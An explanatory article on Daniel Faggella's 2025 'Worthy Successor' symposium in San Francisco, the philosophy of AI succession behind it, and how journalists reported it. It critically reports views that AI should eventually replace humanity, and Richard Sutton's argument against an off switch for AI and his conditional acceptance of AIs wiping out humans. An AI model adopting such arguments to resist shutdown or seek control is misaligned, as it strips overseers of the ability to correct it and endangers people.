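# The 2025 San Francisco "Worthy Successor" symposium and its press reception

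## Daniel Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" before June 2025

In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, invited about 100 people to a mansion in San Francisco for "Worthy Successor", a symposium on what kind of artificial intelligence ought to succeed humanity. The event drew attention because its guests treated the replacement of the human species as something to plan for, and because of who they were said to be. Tangermann, in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, relayed Faggella's claim that they included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion.

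Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual work. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found in *Unsocial Intelligence* that competing definitions of the term rest on incompatible values and assumptions. A posthuman is a being beyond the human species, either descended from humans or built from scratch. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change and extend their own bodies and minds. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend.

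Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Some writers class his idea under the broader label "AI successionism" because a worthy successor would not continue to serve people, which is what most alignment research wants AI systems to do.

### Emerj and The Trajectory

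Faggella earns his living from a much more ordinary kind of AI through his company, Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, which studies how banks, drug makers and retailers use the technology. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, a 2024 podcast interview, Koetsier introduced him as someone who had interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders. Faggella made clear that those interviews are little guide to what experts think of succession. When he spoke to the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, for example, they talked about banking. He told Koetsier that most executives he meets find posthuman questions crazy or too uncomfortable to face, and prefer to suppose that their children will still be enjoying the family lake house in 25 years.

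In *The International Governance of AI*, an essay from after Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, Faggella wrote that humanity needs to decide what it should turn itself into, and to get there without a war. He said he founded Emerj because of this long-term question, and dated his campaign about it to 2013.

In March 2024 Faggella started a podcast, The Trajectory. Its three recurring questions are who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what posthuman future people are or should be moving towards, and what anyone should do about it. Most episodes in its "Worthy Successor" series refer listeners to his essay "A Worthy Successor", subtitled "The Purpose of AGI", which was already in circulation when the podcast began.

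### The argument for a successor

Sutner and Ajao, who host a podcast for the trade publisher TechTarget, quote a definition from Faggella's writing, in which the successor would surpass all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". By writing "subsequently", Faggella makes the large assumption that moral value follows from capability. The case he built around this definition in essays and interviews has three steps.

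Faggella begins with the claim that humanity will not last in its present form. In the governance essay he wrote that every species either dies off or evolves into something else, so the most intelligent beings will eventually not be human. He regards technology as a sped-up evolution that people can slow and steer but cannot stop. This is hard to dispute over millions of years, but he needs a separate forecast to show that humans should expect to give way this century. In the essay he expected both very powerful AI and the artificial enhancement of human brains to become viable between 2040 and 2060. By 2024 he was telling Koetsier that there might be only two or three years left.

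Faggella also claims that far more value is possible than humans can reach. He argues that people matter because of their rich consciousness and their ability to understand and create, so a being with much more of both would matter more. He likes to compare humans with earlier stages of life. In his view, a person's life holds more value than that of a fish with legs, and the fish's holds more than whatever went on among the first amino acids, so later beings could presumably surpass us by as much. He calls what should keep growing *potentia*, a term he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who used it to mean roughly a thing's power to persist and to act. He spoke to Sutner and Ajao of an intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

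He concludes from these two claims that the moral aim of AGI should be a successor worth handing over to, and that an AI which stays a human tool forever would be a failure of ambition. He calls this outlook axiological cosmism. In San Francisco, he later named two traits such a successor must have.

Faggella expects humanity to be "attenuated", his word for fading out, and hopes for "a nice way of bowing out". He told Koetsier that he finds the idea of merging with superhuman minds lovely but doubts that a human would have anything to contribute, comparing this to people consulting goldfinches about criminal law or sewers. The best he could hope for was charity from a superhuman intelligence, which might upload human minds into a computer the size of a sugar cube. They would live through a trillion years of bliss there in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until the intelligence found a more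 productive use for the hardware.

Some of the people Faggella talks to reject the second step. By his account to Koetsier, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, holds that posthuman value does not count, however great, and that what matters is that his children and his own consciousness carry on. Faggella thinks this is wrong. The comparison with amino acids may show that minds can become richer, but it doesn't show that a human being has any reason to give up their own future for the sake of richer minds.

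In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that Faggella kept saying an AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to humans as human values are to a sea snail, and that people should make peace with this. Aaronson answered that some moral rules, such as the Golden Rule, might be as universal as the fact that 5 is prime. If they are not, and future minds have an utterly alien morality, he finds it hard to have any preference about the future those minds inhabit. Faggella replied in the comments that the Golden Rule is probably "a mammalian thing". He hoped Aaronson was right about a deeper moral truth, because it might protect people, but he was not optimistic.

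That reply creates a problem for his own definition. A person who would gladly hand over the future must be able to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one, and has only human standards for doing so. If the successor's values are beyond human understanding, people can check only its power. Faggella had added to the problem in the governance essay, where he asked readers to admit that there is no universal "right" in morality, even though he had already called the course of posthuman intelligence the most important thing conceivable.

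### Why he wants to go slowly

Faggella sorts opinion about AGI with a three-by-three grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. The columns represent goals. "Preservation" means never building anything that goes beyond humanity. "Progression" allows brain enhancement and strong AI, mostly as tools, but keeps human identity and values at the core. "Ascension" means that intelligence continues to develop beyond humans, as it once did beyond fish. The rows represent methods: tight national and international control, collaboration through treaties and bodies like the United Nations, or complete openness with no regulation. Faggella explained the grid on the London Futurists podcast, whose hosts welcomed it as a way out of the quarrel between "accelerationists" and "doomers".

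Faggella places himself at ascension through collaboration. He also told Koetsier that it might make sense to stay in progression for a while first, which brings him closer to ordinary AI safety opinion than his slogan suggests. He places Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, at progression through collaboration, and Bengio is open to a gradual, eventual ascension. The two men differ mainly on how long to wait and how much of the human core to keep.

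Faggella wants to wait because he thinks a worthy successor will not arrive automatically. If companies run the first thing that "smells like strong AI" on as many chips as they can buy, he sees no reason to expect the result to spread anything of value through the galaxy. He also thinks a reckless race will happen by default. In the governance essay, he assumed that people always act in their own interest, that nations and companies seek unassailable power over their rivals, and that a war in the era of AGI could end humanity.

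As a remedy, Faggella proposed a global body with two tasks. It would keep a "living map" of the futures people want and wish to avoid, backed by the public and national leaders. It would also set rules for lawful development and run a task force to detect stockpiling, aggression and reckless projects. He expected this to be far more complicated than nuclear weapons treaties. Planners would start with distant goals and work backwards through scenarios 100 to 200 years away, then 20 to 60 years away, to identify the policies governments need today.

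Faggella's premises make his remedy look unlikely, because states that want unassailable power have no obvious reason to submit to inspectors. He concedes most of this. He thinks agreement on goals is probably impossible, suspects that technology will outpace any bureaucracy, and allows that a united government might come about only through a war that nobody survives. He proposes to assume selfishness and build an order that hedges against it, based if necessary on a shared fear of mutual destruction. The practical steps he lists, including machine translation, student exchanges and the spread of democracy, are worthwhile but much slower than the race he describes.

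Still, his caution is real and predates the publicity. At the time of the symposium he told the magazine Wired that his was "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", a remark Tangermann also reports. He had taken the same line with Koetsier the year before. He wanted AI progress to slow down, but his goal was still a worthy successor.

### The guests before June 2025

By 6 June 2025 Faggella had released 24 interviews, many of them with people who did not want a successor, or did not want one soon. According to The Trajectory's list, the opening series in spring 2024 began with Bengio, followed by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer and funder of AI safety work, who argued for a pause. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, then warned that regulation might do more harm than good. Dileep George of Google DeepMind argued for keeping strong AI "as a Tool, Not a Successor".

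Three of the most determined opponents of the AGI race came on in quick succession that winter, in a series on governance:

- Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, on 27 December 2024, under the title "A Human-First AI Future"
- Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, on 10 January 2025, on "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race"
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, on 24 January 2025, on human augmentation as a safer path

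Even in the "Worthy Successor" series, not all of the nine guests up to that point shared Faggella's view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's episode was titled "AGI That Saves Room for Us", and Aaronson argued for an AGI that would develop human values without replacing them. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, was much closer to Faggella's view of where things were heading. Faggella chose the titles and the questions, and the questions tend to presume that some posthuman future is coming. His critics could object within that framing, but George and Aaronson each got more than an hour, while Tallinn got about 21 minutes.

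### From "mind children" to effective accelerationism

The idea that machines might rightly inherit the world was decades old by then. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw robots that would carry human culture forward without human biology, and he asked readers to think of them as offspring, for whom parents eventually make way. Moravec's picture is comforting largely because it treats the robots as family. Faggella wants more than kinship, because a machine built by people might still be an unworthy successor.

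Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page argued about the idea at a birthday party for Musk in California, in 2015 by most accounts. Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring human life over digital life. The physicist Max Tegmark, who described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), understood Page to believe that digital minds are the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people leave them free. Faggella agrees with Page that being made of silicon doesn't count against a mind, but he denies that leaving digital minds free will almost certainly turn out well.

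Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and reward, has argued that succession is inevitable. He made the case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and gave his most concise version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argues that no single authority speaks for humanity or could impose one plan on it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. The last premise is the weakest, since intelligence may explain why humans dominate other animals, but the most intelligent people seldom rule over other people.

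Faggella's premises about rivalry lead him to much the same forecast as Sutton's, but the two disagree about how to respond. Sutton, whose episode of The Trajectory was titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", urges people to accept succession and prepare for it. Faggella also doubts that humans will keep much control, but he wants them to use what they have, because whoever ends up with power will not necessarily be good.

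Newcomers are most likely to confuse Faggella's position with effective accelerationism, or e/acc. That movement began on Twitter in 2022 among pseudonymous writers, chiefly "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its founders hold that the laws of physics favour systems that capture and use ever more energy, that intelligence and free markets are such systems, and that nobody should hold them back. They profess no particular loyalty to biological life. On Faggella's grid, e/acc shares his column, ascension, but is in a different row, openness. Its founders trust the process to produce something good, whereas he thinks an unguided race may well produce something powerful and empty.

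Faggella is not quite sure of it, though. In the governance essay, he listed among the difficulties the possibility that ungoverned development, and the conflict that came with it, would create a far more capable AI, better able to survive, learn and fill the galaxy. Under his later definition of a worthy successor, in which moral value follows from capability, that would count in its favour. He wrote only that it is impossible to tell which paths would lead to more or less suffering.

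## The June 2025 gathering and its three talks

The symposium took place on a Sunday afternoon shortly before 11 June 2025, in a $30 million mansion on a cliff overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Kylie Robison covered it for Wired, and her article is the main public record of the event. The Center for Genetics and Society republished the article's opening. Robison reported that about a hundred guests drank nonalcoholic cocktails and ate cheese by windows facing the Pacific before gathering for three talks, which were followed by a question session. Faggella had told her in advance that the event was about "posthuman transition", not AGI that serves people as a tool forever.

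Robison described the crowd as AI researchers, philosophers and technologists. Faggella, the organiser, made a grander claim on LinkedIn, writing that his guests included AI founders, people from all the top Western AI labs and most of the important philosophers of AGI. Robison presented this as his boast and named no lab employee who attended. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, a summary for company lawyers in Today's General Counsel, dropped the attribution and described the attendees as "from major AI labs". That may well be true of some of them, since many people in San Francisco work at AI labs, but Faggella is the only source for it.

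None of the three speakers worked at a lab. Ginevra Davis (spelled "Ginevera" in Wired) is a New York writer who was then known for essays on social theory and had not yet published a major one on AI. Michael Edward Johnson is a philosopher and neuroscientist. His short book *Principia Qualia* (2016) inspired the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a consciousness research group that he co-founded and had left by 2023. Faggella spoke last. Johnson had cited Faggella's essay on the worthy successor in a 2024 paper, and Davis now works closely with Johnson.

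### Davis and "cosmic alignment"

Davis began by doubting that machines will ever understand what it is like to be conscious. If they never do, it may be impossible to translate human values into a form they can use. She also thought it would be shortsighted to write human preferences into future systems. She therefore argued for what she called cosmic alignment, in which developers build AI that looks for deeper, universal values that nobody has discovered yet.

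Davis's doubt about machines is a problem for her proposal. If universal values have to do with experience, a machine that cannot grasp experience would struggle to find them. It would have to depend on human reports, but Davis wanted to get beyond human preferences.

She thinks value depends on experience, so she cannot escape this problem by separating the two. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Leaking Timeline, she described herself as a hedonic utilitarian, someone who thinks pleasure is ultimately the only good and suffering the only evil. She argued that positive and negative experience are the basis of value and cannot be reduced to anything else.

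The hosts also asked her whether a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would have to be conscious. She said it would not, but that it would make systematic prediction errors if its model of the world left consciousness out. She seems to mean that these errors would lead the machine to discover that consciousness exists, much as irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led astronomers to Neptune.

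This gets the machine only part of the way to knowing that pain is bad. To predict that people will pay for an anaesthetic, it only needs to know that they avoid pain. It may not even make any errors that it could notice. Johnson's theory of pleasure and pain, which Davis works on with him, assumes that the laws of physics fully describe the causal behaviour of everything, including consciousness. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* spells out this assumption. If it holds, a good enough physical model could predict every flinch and cry without any concept of suffering.

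Even if the machine discovered that suffering is bad, it would still need a reason to care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could understand ethics better than any human and use that understanding only to predict who will try to stop it.

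One of Davis's own examples supports Bostrom. To show that good and bad are real, she asked her hosts to consider a medieval torturer, whose work makes sense only if he is trying to add "maximal negativity" to the world. But such a torturer knows that suffering is bad and inflicts it for that reason.

Davis answered this kind of worry by saying that intelligence "passes through truth-seeking". In her view, any sufficiently intelligent system will find the same bedrock that people found and settle into the same good state. She also used the paperclip story against Eliezer Yudkowsky. Borrowing a point from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, she argued that if human values are only what evolution happened to produce, a person who wants to fill the future with them is also a kind of paperclip maximiser. She thought dystopias were unlikely to last because "suffering is high effort".

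The point about Yudkowsky fairly challenges anyone who treats human values as arbitrary but still wants them to win, but it does not show that a machine would choose better ones. Truth-seeking can explain how the machine comes to believe that suffering is bad, but Davis needs a separate argument that this belief would motivate it, which is the step Bostrom's thesis is about. Causing suffering also does not always take effort. Factory farms cause a great deal of it as a by-product of making meat cheap.

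Others share her optimism about where intelligent minds will end up. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, predicts that independent minds will broadly agree on principles that value consciousness, compassion and the relief of suffering. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* makes a more promising case against Bostrom. It grants that the orthogonality thesis is logically possible, but argues that it is almost certainly wrong as a forecast about superintelligence descended from language models. The forecast is the right thing to challenge, because developers will build only a few of the minds that are possible. But the paper's reason is that such systems would carry the deep structure of human values, so their goodness would be inherited from people, while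 Davis was hoping for a discovery that went beyond people.

It is also unclear how engineers would begin, since a search needs a test of success and people would have to write it. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, which examines Bostrom's related idea of norms shared by advanced civilisations, warns that attempts to step outside the human condition may be doomed, since people reason about morality in language that belongs to human ways of life. Davis came closest to practical advice when one of her hosts described giving his AI agents a rule to promote the good, the true and the beautiful, expand consciousness and reduce suffering. She judged it "more metaphysically sound" than the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. That may be so, but the rule is still a list of values that a person wrote for a machine to follow, which is roughly what she had advised against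 in San Francisco.

### Johnson and the two errors

Johnson argued that people sense that radical change is close but have no principled way of dealing with it. If consciousness is "the home of value", he said, then building AI without understanding consciousness is a dangerous gamble. People might enslave something that can suffer, or trust something that cannot. The possibilities fit in a table:

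| | People use it as a tool | People entrust the future to it |
|---|---|---|
| **It can feel** | They enslave something that can suffer | No mistake about consciousness, though it may still be cruel or foolish |
| **It cannot feel** | No mistake about consciousness | They trust something that cannot suffer; if it displaces conscious life, nothing of value remains |

When people don't know which row a machine belongs in, granting power to every machine that seems to feel makes misplaced trust more likely, while treating them all as tools makes slavery more likely. This is a strong case for research into consciousness.

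The argument is weaker as a dilemma, because people have more than two choices. They can treat a machine decently without letting it run anything, as they do with small children and pets. They can also choose not to build it. Trusting a machine that cannot feel need not end in disaster if the machine looks after beings that can feel. Davis and Johnson themselves distinguish "value vessels" from "value stewards", apparently meaning beings that hold value and beings that take care of it.

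The premise about where value lies is also open to dispute. *On the moral patiency of non-sentient beings (Part 1)* argues that agency and goals matter more fundamentally than consciousness, so an intelligent agent with no feelings might still deserve moral consideration. If so, the lower left cell of the table could also involve an injustice.

Behaviour alone does not show which row a machine is in. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) lists some outward signs that a system judges things good or bad for it, such as consistent preferences and expressions of like or dislike, but cautions that a system may show them without feeling anything. In *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, Campero (2024) gathered 13 proposed indicators of experiences such as pain and pleasure, but noted that researchers have studied these experiences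 less than perception and have fewer established theories of them.

Johnson thinks the answer lies in physics. *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (Johnson, 2024) argues in its abstract that atoms are a sturdier basis for consciousness than bits, and that brains and computers have significantly different physical shapes in the sense relevant to consciousness. If so, a computer could imitate a person perfectly and still feel something quite different, or feel nothing.

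### The symmetry theory of valence

Johnson proposed teaching both people and machines to pursue "the good". He didn't define it precisely, but said it was not mystical and that he hoped science could define it. His reasons for this hope go back to the theory of valence in *Principia Qualia*. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels.

Johnson assumes that some mathematical object could completely describe any moment of experience. An object is more symmetrical the more ways it can be transformed and remain unchanged. A circle is more symmetrical than a square, for example, because it looks the same after any turn, not just quarter turns. He hypothesizes that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the moment. He means this as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system, in a brain or anywhere else.

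QRI puts the hypothesis more formally. Let D be all the brain-imaging data one could collect, and S the space of all possible moments of experience. A function C: D → S would turn a set of data into the object for the corresponding moment, and an "interpreter", I, would then extract the object's properties. Johnson claims that the valence output by I corresponds to the object's symmetry.

Nobody knows what C is. To find it, researchers would have to work out, among other things, which physical stuff carries consciousness and where one mind ends and the next begins. They would also have to choose the right S, because infinitely many other pairs of C and I would give the same readings from different mathematical objects, whose symmetry could differ. Johnson has suggested that the choice may become trivial once the physics is clear. Until then, a defender of the theory can blame any failed prediction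 on the wrong choice of object.

The available evidence is therefore indirect. It mostly concerns symmetry in what people see and hear:

- Pecchinenda, Bertamini and colleagues (2014), in *The Pleasantness of Visual Symmetry*, ran four priming experiments, which test whether seeing a pattern affects how people respond to pleasant and unpleasant words. Symmetrical patterns did produce positive feeling spontaneously, but only under some conditions, and earlier results were mixed.
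- In *Sensory cortical response to uncertainty and low salience*, listeners in Cambridge and Buenos Aires rated consonant musical intervals as more positive than strongly dissonant ones.
- *Electroencephalography reflects the activity of sub-cortical brain regions during approach-withdrawal behaviour* reports a larger difference between left and right prefrontal activity when people listening to music felt good. That counts against a crude version of the theory, in which a happy brain is one whose halves match.

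The results on music and patterns fit Johnson's theory, but they fit a more mundane explanation equally well. This is the "processing fluency" account described in *Crossmodal Harmony*, which holds that people like whatever their senses process easily, such as consonant sounds. None of these experiments measured the symmetry of an experience. In QRI's *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (2020), even a collaborator of Johnson's called the original case a "skeleton of an argument", though he found it really interesting.

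*A review of Principia Qualia* is harsher. The reviewer agreed with much of Johnson's list of problems that a science of consciousness must solve, but complained that he jumps from physics to feelings without explaining the levels between. If physical symmetry were enough for pleasure, a uniform rock would be happy. Johnson had noticed a related difficulty himself when he combined his hypothesis with integrated information theory, which measures how conscious a system is by how far its parts work as a whole. He found that maximising symmetry makes consciousness drop very rapidly, so the most pleasant possible state might be barely conscious.

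He replied that symmetry often appears at several scales simultaneously, which might let the theory extend from physics to ordinary experience, and that a 2023 paper of his proposes better tests. He also said that he had moved away from hedonic utilitarianism as a practical ethics and now believes in virtue ethics. This matters for his San Francisco talk because, if the good is more than pleasure, even a proven theory of valence would not define it. A formula for pleasure would also be useful to people with bad intentions. Johnson declined to publish a formal account of pain in his book because he feared that it could be dangerous, so he evidently does not think that knowing what is good or bad is enough to make anyone behave well.

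### Faggella's two traits

Faggella argued that a successor must not only outlive humanity but also create new kinds of meaning and value, and that this requires both consciousness and autopoiesis. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, meaning "self-making", in the 1970s to describe how a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Faggella extends the term to a system's ability to keep evolving and to generate new experiences and powers.

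Self-copying factories that redesigned themselves as they spread through the galaxy, but had no experience, would have autopoiesis without consciousness. Faggella fears that the present AI race will lead to something much like this. The uploaded minds in his sugar cube would have consciousness without autopoiesis. They would feel wonderful but never become anything more, and he does not want that to be the purpose of intelligence.

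Naming consciousness as a separate requirement improves on Faggella's earlier definition, in which moral value followed from capability. An AI that conquered the galaxy without feeling anything would no longer qualify as a worthy successor. He has kept to the two traits since, and part of Wright's interview with him in *AI After Us* (2026) covers them.

A digital machine may not be able to have either. In the interview *David Pearce* (2026), the philosopher David Pearce told Faggella that a digital mind is a contradiction in terms, because only nervous systems bind many sensations into one experience. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman argued on the same podcast that better computation will not bring a machine to life, because living things build themselves out of matter while computers only move symbols around. He took the prospect of self-building robots more seriously. Jaeger (2023)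 also argues that organisms and algorithms differ in kind, because an algorithm operates in a "small world" where every problem is well defined. But the implant entrepreneur Connor Glass, another of Faggella's guests, thinks that AI already meets his definition of life.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) would link the two traits. It proposes that a feeling is good or bad according to how fast a system senses itself moving towards or away from the states that would end it. A language model does nothing to keep its own power on and has no internal sense of its supply, so on this theory nothing feels good or bad to it, however clever it becomes. A machine would have to sustain itself before it could suffer or enjoy anything. The theory is as unproven as Johnson's, but if it is right, capability and moral value are more separate than Faggella supposes.

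The traits could also conflict. A system that keeps evolving may lose whatever does not help it survive and spread, which might include consciousness. Faggella wants a successor that keeps evolving, but the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry told him that evolvability is the real danger of advanced AI, more than superintelligence or consciousness.

The two philosophers Faggella cited are in a similar tension. Spinoza held that each thing strives to persist in its own being. Grosse Wiesmann (2013), in *Spinoza's Conatus and Nietzsche's Will to Power*, shows that Friedrich Nietzsche developed his idea of the will to power partly in opposition to this, replacing self-preservation with the increase of power. Faggella borrowed *potentia* from Spinoza, but his demand that it keep growing into new forms is closer to Nietzsche. A thing that never stops changing, however, may not preserve much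 of what it was, including whatever made it worthy when people handed over to it.

All this rests on his axiological cosmism ("axiological" comes from the Greek for "worth"), which holds mainly that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered and that the purpose of intelligence is to expand what is possible and valuable. He thinks people should stop treating human needs as the measure of everything, accept that the human form will not last, and build something able to find value that they cannot.

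Having both traits would not make a successor good, though. A conscious sadist that kept inventing new experiences, most of them agonising for others, would have both. Davidad told Faggella in 2026 that a worthy successor needs wisdom, which he defined as a grasp of facts about what ought to be. He said that spreading intelligence and power across the cosmos matters only to the extent that wisdom spreads too. Other guests have stressed one trait over the other. Faggella titled the cosmologist Martin Rees's episode "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and the economist Robin Hanson's "A Successor Must be Adaptive".

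### Where the talks agree and conflict

All three speakers assumed that superintelligence is coming, and none wanted human preferences to be its final standard. Each treated conscious experience as central to what matters. Each also deferred the most important part, since Davis's universal values, Johnson's "good" and most of Faggella's value have yet to be found.

They disagree about whether a machine can take part in it. If Davis is right that machines may never understand consciousness because they will never have it, Faggella's successor cannot be a machine. Johnson's physics allows for conscious machines, but perhaps not on today's kind of computer. They also differ on when to build. Johnson's argument is a reason to do the science first, and Faggella also wants to wait. Davis came to argue in 2026 that intelligence can be trusted to find the good by itself, and anyone who believes that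 has less reason to wait.

The deepest conflict is over the purpose of a successor. Davis told her hosts on Leaking Timeline that there is "no value in having the end be better than the beginning", and that what counts is the total amount of good experience in between. A universe packed with Faggella's blissful sugar cubes would be close to ideal by that measure, but would fall short by his because it had stopped growing.

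## How journalists reported it, June 2025 to June 2026

Wired published Kylie Robison's article, *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World*, on 11 June 2025, within days of the symposium. She wrote it as a dispatch from a strange party. She remarked that people who treat the end of humanity as a logistics problem might seem niche, but for AI workers in San Francisco this was a typical Sunday. She was joking, but also claiming that such views are ordinary in the city's AI industry, and her main evidence was the party.

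Robison twice interrupted her account to warn readers that the speakers' assumptions were in dispute. After Ginevra Davis's talk, she cited critics who call language models "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase in a 2021 paper to mean that the models string words together by probability without understanding them. Robison noted that the symposium skipped this debate and started from the assumption that superintelligence would arrive. That is a fair point about the afternoon as a whole but an odd reply to Davis, who had just said that machines may never understand consciousness.

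The other aside, in brackets after the account of Michael Edward Johnson's talk, was that experts disagree sharply about machine consciousness. Johnson could have readily accepted this, since that disagreement makes his warning more pressing.

She ended the article with Faggella's remark that the group wanted, "if anything", to slow AI down "to make sure we're going in the right direction". The remark reads as a twist after three talks on what should come after humanity, and a reader who stopped halfway could easily have taken him for an accelerationist.

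### Articles written from Wired's article

Other outlets picked up the story without doing their own reporting. At Futurism, a technology news site, Tangermann called the guests "a group of the top minds in AI" and repeated Faggella's reason for holding the event, that people at the big labs know AGI will probably end humanity but keep quiet because "the incentives don't permit it". But Tangermann dismissed the whole subject as largely fantastical, saying AGI "isn't even close to existing".

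He based his view of AGI on *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that Apple researchers had released the week before. The paper tested "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, on gradually harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy collapsed completely. The finding covered only models from early 2025 and a handful of puzzles, so it could not show how far away AGI was.

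Tangermann's judgement has held up poorly. By late 2026, AI systems were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Ordinary news reporting had changed in tone too. In the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, and noted that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. The guests' assumption that a successor might arrive soon no longer looks like fantasy, though none of this makes one desirable.

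Today's General Counsel condensed the story into a few paragraphs for company lawyers. It added a complaint that climate change and threats to democracy were going unacknowledged, and advised them to prepare for questions about intellectual property, liability for autonomous systems and long-term existential risk. The advice is sensible, though none of the three talks was about law.

The coverage distorted Johnson's argument most. Tangermann mentioned only one of the two mistakes Johnson had warned of, enslavement, and gave it the wrong cause, writing that people must teach machines to pursue "the good" or risk enslaving a being that can suffer. Johnson was worried about what people might do to machines, but Today's General Counsel presented his warning as the more familiar one about the danger machines pose to people, describing them as "entities we cannot control or trust".

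The Center for Genetics and Society avoided such mistakes by reprinting Robison's own words, but it reprinted only her opening. Its readers therefore saw her mentions of the mansion and the end of humanity without Faggella's closing remark.

### The "Cheerful Apocalyptics"

In October 2025 the writer David A. Price broadened the coverage from one party to a school of thought in an essay for the Wall Street Journal. He wrote that he had been used to two camps in AI, optimists who thought alignment would be no problem and "doomers" who wanted a time-out before AI killed everyone. Then he came across a post by Richard Sutton, who asked why an AI that became smarter than people, and so could become more powerful, shouldn't do so. Price called people with this attitude the "Cheerful Apocalyptics".

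Sutton told Price that AI systems are more like children than like other inventions, and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK".

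That is a startling thing for a Turing Award winner to say on the record, but it is conditional, and Sutton did not say the condition holds. His comparison with children is less persuasive. Parents who don't want an off switch for their child still want police and courts to restrain the adult the child may become, and nobody has yet built an equivalent that could restrain a machine more powerful than the police.

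Price also interviewed Faggella, who told him, with an obscenity, that the eternal home of moral value would not be "opposable thumbs". Price found two value judgements behind the cheerfulness: a distaste for the human body as slow and fragile, and a version of "might makes right". "Might makes right" is a reasonable description of Sutton's post, but it fits Faggella less well because he denies that the strongest AI would automatically deserve to take over.

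Other outlets then retold Price's essay, as they had Wired's article. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of mostly extracts, dated the argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk to 2017, the year of Max Tegmark's book, instead of 2015, the date in Price's essay. Landymore made a larger mistake in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Futurism's second article on the subject. He wrote that the proponents want to release advanced artificial life whatever happens, and counted Faggella among them. Four months earlier, Futurism had quoted Faggella as wanting to slow AI down.

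Landymore added, in the industry's favour, that Sutton is not "calling the shots at big tech firms". He also objected that the proponents treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that being the stepping stone is an important cosmic role. This isn't really a contradiction, since something can matter a great deal until it has served its purpose and not at all afterwards. He made a stronger point when he asked why anyone should regard serving that purpose as a cosmic duty.

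The headlines strayed further from the reporting than the articles did:

| Headline | What the reporting supported | What the headline left out |
|---|---|---|
| Wired: "Inside the AI Party at the End of the World" | About 100 people heard three talks on what should follow humanity | The host wants AI progress to slow down |
| Tangermann: "Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity" | Some guests were AI researchers; the claims about their standing came from Faggella | The philosophers and writers, including the speakers |
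| Today's General Counsel: "AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future" | The same event | Faggella had already decided that humanity should give way |
| Slashdot: "Unconcerned If AI Defeats Humanity" | Sutton would accept extinction if humans were holding the universe back | Sutton's "if" |
| Landymore: "Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind" | Sutton and Faggella gave their views openly to a national newspaper | The openness, and the difference between accepting an outcome and hoping for it |

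### The second symposium, in New York

Faggella had held another "Worthy Successor" symposium by then, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, which Vox published on 28 May 2026. The event was invitation-only, and Faggella let her in on condition that she quote nobody by name except the keynote speakers.

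Under those terms she could name organizations whose people attended, which Robison had not done. She listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. This is much better evidence than Faggella's LinkedIn post about the San Francisco guests, because a reporter vouched for it. It doesn't show how many lab employees came, how senior they were or what they thought of the event.

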